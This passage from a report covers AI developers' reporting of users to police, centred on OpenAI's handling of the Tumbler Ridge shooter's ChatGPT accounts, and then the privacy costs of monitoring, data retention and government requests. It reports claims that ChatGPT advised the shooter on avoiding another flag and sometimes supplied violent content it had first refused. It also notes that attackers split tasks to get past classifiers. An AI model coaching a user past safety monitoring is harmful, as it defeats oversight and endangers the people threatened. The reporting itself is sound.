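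A company will also send more reports if it gains users, lets them upload more images or improves its detection. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new detection tool and resources for other developers, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. If other companies adopt the tool, they may send more reports too. A drop in reports could be a bad sign, because the company might have stopped looking.

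OpenAI's total is about eight times Anthropic's. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude and can generate images, so the difference doesn't show that its users behave worse.

Threats of violence reach the police by a different route.

| | Child sexual abuse material | Threats of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Does US law require a report? | Yes | No |
| What leads OpenAI to report? | Abuse material or a child in danger | An imminent and credible risk to others |
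| Who reviews it before the police? | OpenAI, then the national center | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's latest count | 126,597 in six months, or about 700 a day | Over 200 in three months, or about two a day |

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence. After human reviewers assessed the account, OpenAI banned it but didn't report it to the police. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time (O'Leary, 2026).

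The Wall Street Journal reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to alert the police. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to do so, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. No court has ruled on that allegation. The disagreement seems to have gone beyond this one account. In *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*, Wells cites unnamed sources who described similar concerns about other users.

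Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed this one.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she shot dead five students and an educator before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a local newspaper for not reporting the first account.

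Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who read large parts of both accounts. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. ChatGPT reportedly advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid another flag and sometimes gave her violent content that it had first refused. On the day of the attack, she asked it about school shootings. OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

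OpenAI has argued in court that the plaintiffs quoted the conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI also says that she complained about stricter answers after an update in late 2025, said she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

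The 1,800 refusals support OpenAI's case because they show that the model often declined to help. They also hurt it, because the model identified a request it shouldn't fulfil each time, and it is unusual for one person to get that many refusals. How bad this looks for OpenAI depends on how many of the refusals came from the second account and whether they ever reached a human reviewer.

Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting almost eight months later. Officers might have found weapons and a teenager in serious trouble, or they might have left after accepting an explanation that the scenarios were fiction.

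### OpenAI's looser test

OpenAI had apparently begun to change its criteria before the shooting. In the letter, dated 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" the company had started working with mental health, behavioural and policing experts to decide when a conversation justifies a report. OpenAI no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it will report them. O'Leary said OpenAI would report the account from June 2025 if the company discovered it today.

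Suppose a user writes every night about shooting classmates but never mentions a date, a particular school or a gun. Reviewers applying the old criteria could have decided that this wasn't a plan. Under the new ones, they can also consider how long the user has been writing about it, whether the user admires earlier attackers and what else is going on in the user's life.

OpenAI still describes its test as an "imminent and credible" risk. But if it would now report an account whose owner attacked almost eight months later, its reviewers can't be applying "imminent" literally. They may be reading it as closer to "could happen at any time". That reading is sensible, since few attackers tell a chatbot when they will act, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know when OpenAI will report a user.

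If OpenAI loosened its criteria in late 2025, it had already banned an account that met the new ones, and the shooting was still months away. O'Leary doesn't mention reviewing earlier bans. Such a review would take fairly little work, provided that OpenAI still had the conversations, because it would cover only accounts that staff had already banned for violence.

O'Leary also committed OpenAI to setting up direct contacts with Canadian police, getting better at recognising banned users who return, and periodically reassessing the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. Reassessing the thresholds could matter as much as the new criteria, because reviewers can't report an account the software never flags.

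### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026, according to a post it published on 30 October (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI reported at most about one in a million of them that quarter.

The post gives no figure for earlier quarters, so readers can't tell how much the looser test changed the number of referrals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the post also doesn't break the referrals down by place or outcome. It is unclear whether most of the 200 people were planning attacks or venting.

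OpenAI wrote that the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories as support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom police accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

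In the Brazilian case, a referral may have protected a child, but the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty. The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, this is a serious flaw, because the replies could show whether the man was describing a plan, answering leading questions or making up a story.

The dates also show that this referral isn't one of the 200. If the man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, police arrested him around 20 June, before the third quarter began.

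OpenAI promises more information in a Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and every six months after that. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans for violence. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger, though OpenAI would need the police to report what they found.

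According to the same post, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on hurting someone. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending the chat stops the model from reinforcing the fixation but, like a ban, also prevents reviewers from seeing what the user would have written next.

### Other developers

OpenAI's competitors publish so little about their referrals that it is hard to compare their thresholds with OpenAI's. Anthropic had ten days to investigate the hackers it calls GTG-1002, but it might have only hours if a user threatened a school, so that case is a poor guide to its threshold. Chinese providers have less choice because the law requires them to report users.

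Differences in how companies report users matter because people can switch. Van Rootselaar apparently told ChatGPT that she would switch. If OpenAI reports more users and a competitor reports none, some of the most dangerous users may move to the competitor.

### The case for reporting more

Many attackers tell someone what they intend to do. A 2019 US Secret Service study of attacks on American schools found that most of the attackers had communicated their intent beforehand. Attackers used to tell a friend or write in a diary, but some now tell a chatbot, and the company that runs it may be the only one able to warn anybody.

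An unnecessary police visit is also much less bad than a shooting. If one referral in 100 prevented an attack that would have killed eight people, police would make 12 or 13 visits for each life saved, and most people would probably accept that. If only one in 10,000 did, police would make 1,250 visits for each life saved, and some of those would go badly. These rates are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published anything that would show which is closer to the truth.

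It would be fairer to judge the June 2025 decision by how many of the accounts OpenAI banned for violence that month seemed as alarming as Van Rootselaar's than by what happened afterwards. If there were three, OpenAI should clearly have reported them all, but the decision is easier to understand if there were 5,000, since nearly all of them would have belonged to people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI hasn't released this number either.

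### The case against

Most flags for rare dangers are false, and a looser test for reporting makes it more likely that reviewers will let some of the false ones through. Some of the people wrongly reported will be unwell. For example, many new mothers have unwanted thoughts of harming their baby, but those who are horrified by the thoughts very rarely act on them. A mother who confides such thoughts to ChatGPT needs reassurance and perhaps a doctor, and she may never tell anyone again if the police come to her door instead.

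A psychiatrist would recognise this quickly, which is a good reason for OpenAI to consult mental health experts on difficult cases. But the experts can help only if the first reviewer realises the case is difficult.

Police visits can also be dangerous, since armed officers sometimes injure or kill people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI limits this risk somewhat by applying its test only to people who may harm others. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI said it directs users at risk of self-harm to crisis lines, professionals or people they trust. But the two groups overlap. Van Rootselaar's accounts contained images of self-harm as well as violence against others.

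Some people may stop confiding in chatbots. According to Futurism, many users were furious to learn that OpenAI reports some conversations to the police. One blogger thought it reasonable to suspect that ChatGPT was passing "interesting" conversations to the US government. A public defender asked what this would mean for lawyers who use AI to sort through evidence.

Anger isn't evidence that people changed their behaviour, though, since many people complain about a service and keep using it. If dangerous users did stop confiding in ChatGPT, the police would lose warnings and ChatGPT could no longer urge those users to get help. But ChatGPT suggested professional help to Van Rootselaar more than 500 times, so such suggestions may do little in the worst cases.

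The risk is different in countries where the police serve an abusive government. Suppose a man whose brother died in custody tells ChatGPT that he wants to kill the interior minister. He may mean it, and the minister has a right to live. But if OpenAI reports him, the police could torture him and arrest his friends. Sending the report through the FBI doesn't solve this, because OpenAI can't control what happens after the FBI passes it on. Neither O'Leary's letter nor the April post explains whether there are police forces that OpenAI won't contact.

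It would help if companies could warn someone other than the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. In April it announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted person for the company to notify when they may need support. A relative can judge a strange message better than an officer who has never met the user, but the relative might be the intended victim.

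### Is there a duty to warn?

By September 2026, OpenAI faced 37 claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia also sued the company that month. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province's premier blamed OpenAI for the latest suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

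People generally have no legal duty to warn others about what a third person might do. A California case made psychotherapists an exception. A student named Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. Her parents sued, and California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. California has since limited the duty to serious threats against someone the therapist can reasonably identify.

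OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's "special duty to warn". It has hundreds of millions of users and no clinical relationship with them. Even a therapist might have had no duty to warn in this case if the messages from June 2025 described imaginary shootings in no particular place.

The plaintiffs can answer that the duty depends on knowledge, not on a medical degree. OpenAI's staff had read the messages, found them serious enough to ban the user and discussed calling the police. This makes Tumbler Ridge a stronger case than the one over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues in the Florida case that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says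 Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has also had to argue that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company.

OpenAI's position is also in tension with Altman's call for conversations with ChatGPT to have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. For therapists, one limit on that privacy is the duty to protect a threatened person. One can support privacy for users without a duty to protect others, but OpenAI would then have to explain why a chatbot should be more confidential than a psychologist.

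A court that imposed the duty might lead companies to review fewer messages. If OpenAI is liable because its reviewers read the messages, a competitor could protect itself by having no reviewers. A court could prevent this by also holding companies responsible for what they should have known, but then companies would have a strong incentive to report even harmless users, such as people writing thrillers.

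Telling the police isn't always enough, either. Poddar's therapist notified the campus police, but nobody warned Tarasoff. The police detained Poddar, decided he was rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her.

OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits on two grounds. In September it argued that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). If the judge agrees, a Californian rule about therapists will probably carry less weight. OpenAI also argued that it had no duty to warn. It filed that argument weeks before it became public on 7 December, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026). The judge has ordered the release of most of the chat excerpts in the case.

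### Canada's bill

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would require companies that run AI chatbots to act responsibly and to have crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Such protocols could range from showing a helpline number to calling the police.

Parliament was still considering the bill in early December. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a House of Commons committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). MediaPolicy.ca expects changes to the bill. Geist told the same committee that the bill leaves many issues to later regulations (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more, according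 to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

In late September, after the Mother Jones report, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija (2026) wrote in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it wasn't clear whether Carney meant Bill C-34 or a new law.

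A law requiring companies to report threats would face constitutional limits on searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the bill may affect. OpenAI can read a user's messages under its own rules and decide to call the police, but if the state ordered it to read everyone's messages and report what it found, a court might treat that as a search by the state.

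## What monitoring and disclosure cost users in privacy

OpenAI can report a threat of violence only because its software scans what people type and its staff read some of what the software flags. Nearly everyone whose messages go through this process has done nothing wrong, but they still lose some privacy. How much they lose depends on their type of account and how long the company keeps their messages.

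### Who reads a conversation, and how long it lasts

Software checks almost every conversation. Employees mostly see conversations that have been flagged, though users can also submit their own. If someone clicks the thumbs-down button under one of Claude's answers, Anthropic keeps the related data for five years.

Anthropic also keeps flagged conversations longer. When someone deletes an ordinary Claude chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. If automated systems flag the chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic doesn't promise to delete the chat sooner if the flag turns out to be wrong, so the thriller writer's scene about smuggling a gun into a stadium could stay on file long after a reviewer had dismissed the flag. An older version of Anthropic's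 *Privacy Policy* also allowed the company to train its safety team's models on flagged chats.

The table compares the main retention periods. Google's date from 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | 18 months by default |
| Flagged or reviewed chats | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 | Up to 3 years after human review |
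| Business use through the API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | 30 days for Fable and Mythos | 55 days for the Gemini API |
| Zero retention | For approved customers | For most other models; for Fable, some customers | For approved cloud customers |

Zero data retention means the developer doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers once it has processed a request. But OpenAI still keeps any image its classifier flags as possibly showing child sexual abuse, so staff can check it. Some product features also store data for customers with zero retention.

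OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to its consumer plans (Free, Plus, Go and Pro), according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Businesses such as banks can negotiate better terms for their files than consumers get, even when the consumer is a teenager asking about depression.

### What developers miss when they keep less

Even with zero retention, a classifier can check each request as it arrives, but it can't connect that request with one from last week. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. GTG-1002's operators exploited the same gap when they split their attack into small, harmless-looking jobs.

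Keeping messages for 30 days helps investigators, but it doesn't cover long campaigns. One Chinese actor used Claude for nine months, partly against Vietnamese targets. If Anthropic had kept only the last 30 days of messages, and the actor had used Claude at a steady rate, investigators who found the account at the end could have read only about a ninth of the account's messages.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. It predicted in a risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential for catching attacks that span several requests. A week after that report, OpenAI announced an alternative, and Anthropic soon softened its rule. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay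 in your cloud*, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until they get Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic may consider those customers low-risk, and it may also have worried about losing them.

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, in which the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related conversations together. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. The customer can choose to share more, for example to appeal a penalty.

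Storing only risk labels instead of conversations should catch some patterns that single-request checks miss, but it leaves investigators with little evidence. Anthropic identified three Iranian propaganda bodies partly because staff named their employers in conversations with Claude. A label such as "influence operation, high severity" wouldn't have revealed those names. An honest security firm would also have to show OpenAI its confidential work to prove that a flag was wrong, while an attacker would decline to share anything.

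OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a customer if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Staff may then read what the classifiers flag. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first, so a malicious customer would know to stop before OpenAI starts keeping its data.

### Finding patterns without reading chats

Developers also want to know how people use their models in general, which doesn't require knowing who said what. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. It works in four steps:

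1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the system drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. Another automated check removes descriptions that could still identify someone, and analysts see only the groups that remain.

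Suppose 4,000 people ask for help with cover letters and three ask how to organise a strike at the same small factory. The analyst sees a group about cover letters but doesn't see the strike requests. This protects the three people, because the factory's owner might otherwise guess who they were.

The same rule would hide three people trying to make a nerve agent. Clio is best at finding misuse common to many accounts. In 2024 it helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though none of their conversations broke the rules on its own.

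A group's description isn't enough to justify banning the people in it. In a test on invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, which is accurate enough to show overall patterns but not to judge one person. If Clio found 2,000 accounts "writing fake product reviews" and a tenth belonged to researchers building a detector for fake reviews, banning the whole group would ban 200 innocent users. Anthropic said it didn't use Clio's output for automated enforcement. To ban anyone, investigators have to find out which accounts are involved and read some of their conversations, which gives up some of the privacy that Clio initially protects.

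Clio's privacy also depends on models following instructions and on a minimum group size. A determined attacker might get around the minimum by opening many accounts and writing conversations similar to the target's, so that the group becomes large enough to survive. In 2025, Google researchers described a system called Urania that does a similar job with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the results. The system adds random noise, so that for any possible result:

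probability with your conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it

If ε is 1, including your conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise, which makes rare topics even harder to see.

Other systems give up some of this anonymity to help with enforcement. The hierarchical summaries that Sumers and colleagues described usually cover one user, so a worrying summary can be traced directly to an account. Private Safety Processing also helps OpenAI decide whether to penalise a particular customer, but it hides the text.

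### When a government asks

A government can demand any user data a company has kept. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), US authorities need a subpoena, court order or equivalent to get a user's name, e-mail address or payment details, and a warrant or equivalent to get conversations. The table lists the first kind of request as "non-content" and the second as "content". The percentages are the share of requests that led to a disclosure.

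| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 (62%) | 8 (75%) | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (75%) | 13 (77%) | 1 (100%) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (65%) | 75 (83%) | 10 (10%) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (35%) | 2 (100%) | 0 |

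In two years, requests to OpenAI for basic account details grew about 21-fold and requests for conversations about 18-fold. The numbers are still tiny compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. ChatGPT gained users over that period, and police have probably learned that a suspect's chats can be evidence. OpenAI's referrals to police may also add to the count, since an officer who gets a tip about a user may come back with a warrant for the rest of the conversation.

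OpenAI's overview page for early 2026 gives only the number of government requests the company received, not how often it handed over data. One request can also cover several people. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed non-content data in response to 146 requests, covering 307 accounts, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

Anthropic disclosed data less often than OpenAI in response to non-content requests, but 20 requests are too few to show that it resists more. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* says the company encourages agencies to ask its business customers directly, so some requests may have gone to them instead. Anthropic also received seven preservation requests, which ask a company to keep data while the authorities get a warrant. OpenAI keeps data under such requests for 90 days and can extend this by another 90, so deleting a chat may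 be useless once the police have asked OpenAI to preserve it.

Police can make an emergency request for user data without a warrant when someone may die or be seriously hurt. Suppose a girl has vanished and her parents find that she was asking ChatGPT about meeting an older man. An officer who wants her chats from OpenAI must explain the emergency, why there is no time for normal legal process and how the data would help. OpenAI then decides whether to disclose the chats. In late 2025, it disclosed data for one of ten emergency requests. The other nine could have been weak, or could have concerned accounts OpenAI couldn't find.

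Users are more likely to learn about a government data request than about a referral. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell the user about a request unless the law forbids it or there is another reason not to, such as an emergency, and OpenAI promises to do so before disclosing the data. A user whom OpenAI refers to the police may first learn of it when an officer comes to their door. Referrals are also more common than emergency requests. There were over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 28 emergency requests in the first half of the year.

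Secret national security demands are harder to count. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such demands for the second half of 2025, because US law allows companies to publish only ranges. Anthropic reports its range once a year, after a year's delay. Google publishes totals for all its services together, so readers can't tell how many requests concern Gemini.

### Banned users in public reports

A threat report may also quote or describe what a banned user wrote. Anthropic quoted the Bangladeshi propagandist's admission that the news was fake, and OpenAI described the status reports of a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, though neither user expected other people to read what they had written.

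There are good reasons to publish some of these details. Editors who bought articles from invented journalists need to know the names, and other platforms can use the same details to find more accounts. A quotation is also better evidence of intent than a company's assurance that it found such evidence. Naming a firm that sells fake voters or spying software can warn its future customers and targets.

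People may still be identifiable when a report leaves out their names. Few people have been editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, and colleagues of the consultant who built Mali's surveillance system could probably guess who it was. Anthropic took more care with its biology cases, withholding countries and institutions.

People and firms have little protection if a company wrongly accuses them. A user can appeal a ban, but getting the account back doesn't repair the user's reputation. A firm could sue for defamation or demand a correction, but if it never owned the account, it has no logs to defend itself with. Stolen API keys make this worse, because a careless report could attribute an attacker's words to the key's owner.

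OpenAI made a mistake of this kind when it reported that Stop News had partnerships with British websites. The partnerships were probably fictional, but until OpenAI corrected its account, a reader could have thought the sites' owners were willing partners in a Russian propaganda campaign.

Developers usually say how confident they are, as Anthropic did about the user recruiting informants in Syria, but readers may not remember the caveats. Before naming a firm, a developer could ask it for comment, as newspapers do. Asking might warn a guilty firm, but that matters less if the developer has already closed its accounts.

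### Lawsuits over chat records

Private lawsuits can affect far more users than police requests do. OpenAI promises business customers that it will remove deleted conversations within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them", and makes a similar promise to consumers. In May 2025, a US judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Until late September, the order prevented millions of people who had nothing to do with the case from fully deleting their chats. It covered free and most paid ChatGPT accounts, but not Enterprise, Edu or zero-retention customers.

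The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Removing a name does little to protect a user who has described their illness, employer and home town in the same conversation.

OpenAI (2026) says that when a lawsuit seeks a particular user's data, the company will notify the user before disclosing the data if notice is legal and appropriate. Notice at least gives the user a chance to object.

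### The Tumbler Ridge records

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, two disputes arose over what OpenAI must reveal about the ChatGPT use of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who is dead and can't object. When British Columbia sued in September, its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the provincial government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

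The first dispute is with the province's privacy commissioner. The commissioner's office asked OpenAI for information about its policies and practices and its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar, but OpenAI didn't comply. The office opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered the company to provide the information, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order. OIPC's *Newsroom*, the commissioner's list of announcements, showed no outcome as of 25 November.

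The investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers, including whether those answers might influence someone's behaviour. This is a question about protecting users, and it is hard to answer without seeing what ChatGPT told this user, though an order can still cover more than an investigation needs.

Four Canadian privacy regulators jointly investigated ChatGPT and found that OpenAI had failed to respect privacy laws, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, Scassa observes that large American companies such as OpenAI seem to like challenging these regulators' power to investigate them.

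The second dispute was in the California federal court hearing the lawsuits over the shooting. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers tried to block the release of thousands of messages between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal everything and ordered the records released on 8 December with narrow redactions.

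Corley rejected each of OpenAI's main arguments, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports:

- OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law, but nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month, and the province itself opposed sealing.
- It cited the continuing police investigation, but the police hadn't asked the court to seal anything.
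- It cited the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, but failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT.

The ruling on the Stored Communications Act could matter to other users. OpenAI's policy on preservation requests and Anthropic's report both cite a section of the act. If later courts decide that the act doesn't cover chatbots, users will depend more on the constitution and on companies' promises to insist on a warrant. Corley found only that OpenAI hadn't made its case, not that the act excludes chatbots.

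At the plaintiffs' request, Judge Corley kept some conversations sealed for now, including tactical advice on making explosives and other weapons. This protects the public, since other people could follow the advice. The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused because ChatGPT's answers to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the case.

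OpenAI was invoking British Columbia's privacy law in California while resisting an order from the office that enforces that law. That doesn't prove bad faith. The logs may contain private details about Van Rootselaar's surviving relatives, and a company that handed over users' chats without objecting would deserve criticism too. But the logs also contain evidence about OpenAI's product, so the company had its own reasons to keep them secret. When a user can't speak for themselves, it is easy to confuse the company's interests with theirs.

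OpenAI had also used the logs to defend itself while it was trying to keep them sealed. Its claim that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar more than 1,800 times came from those conversations, and the public couldn't check it. The release may let outsiders check part of the claim, but probably not the refusals in the weapons conversations that remain sealed.
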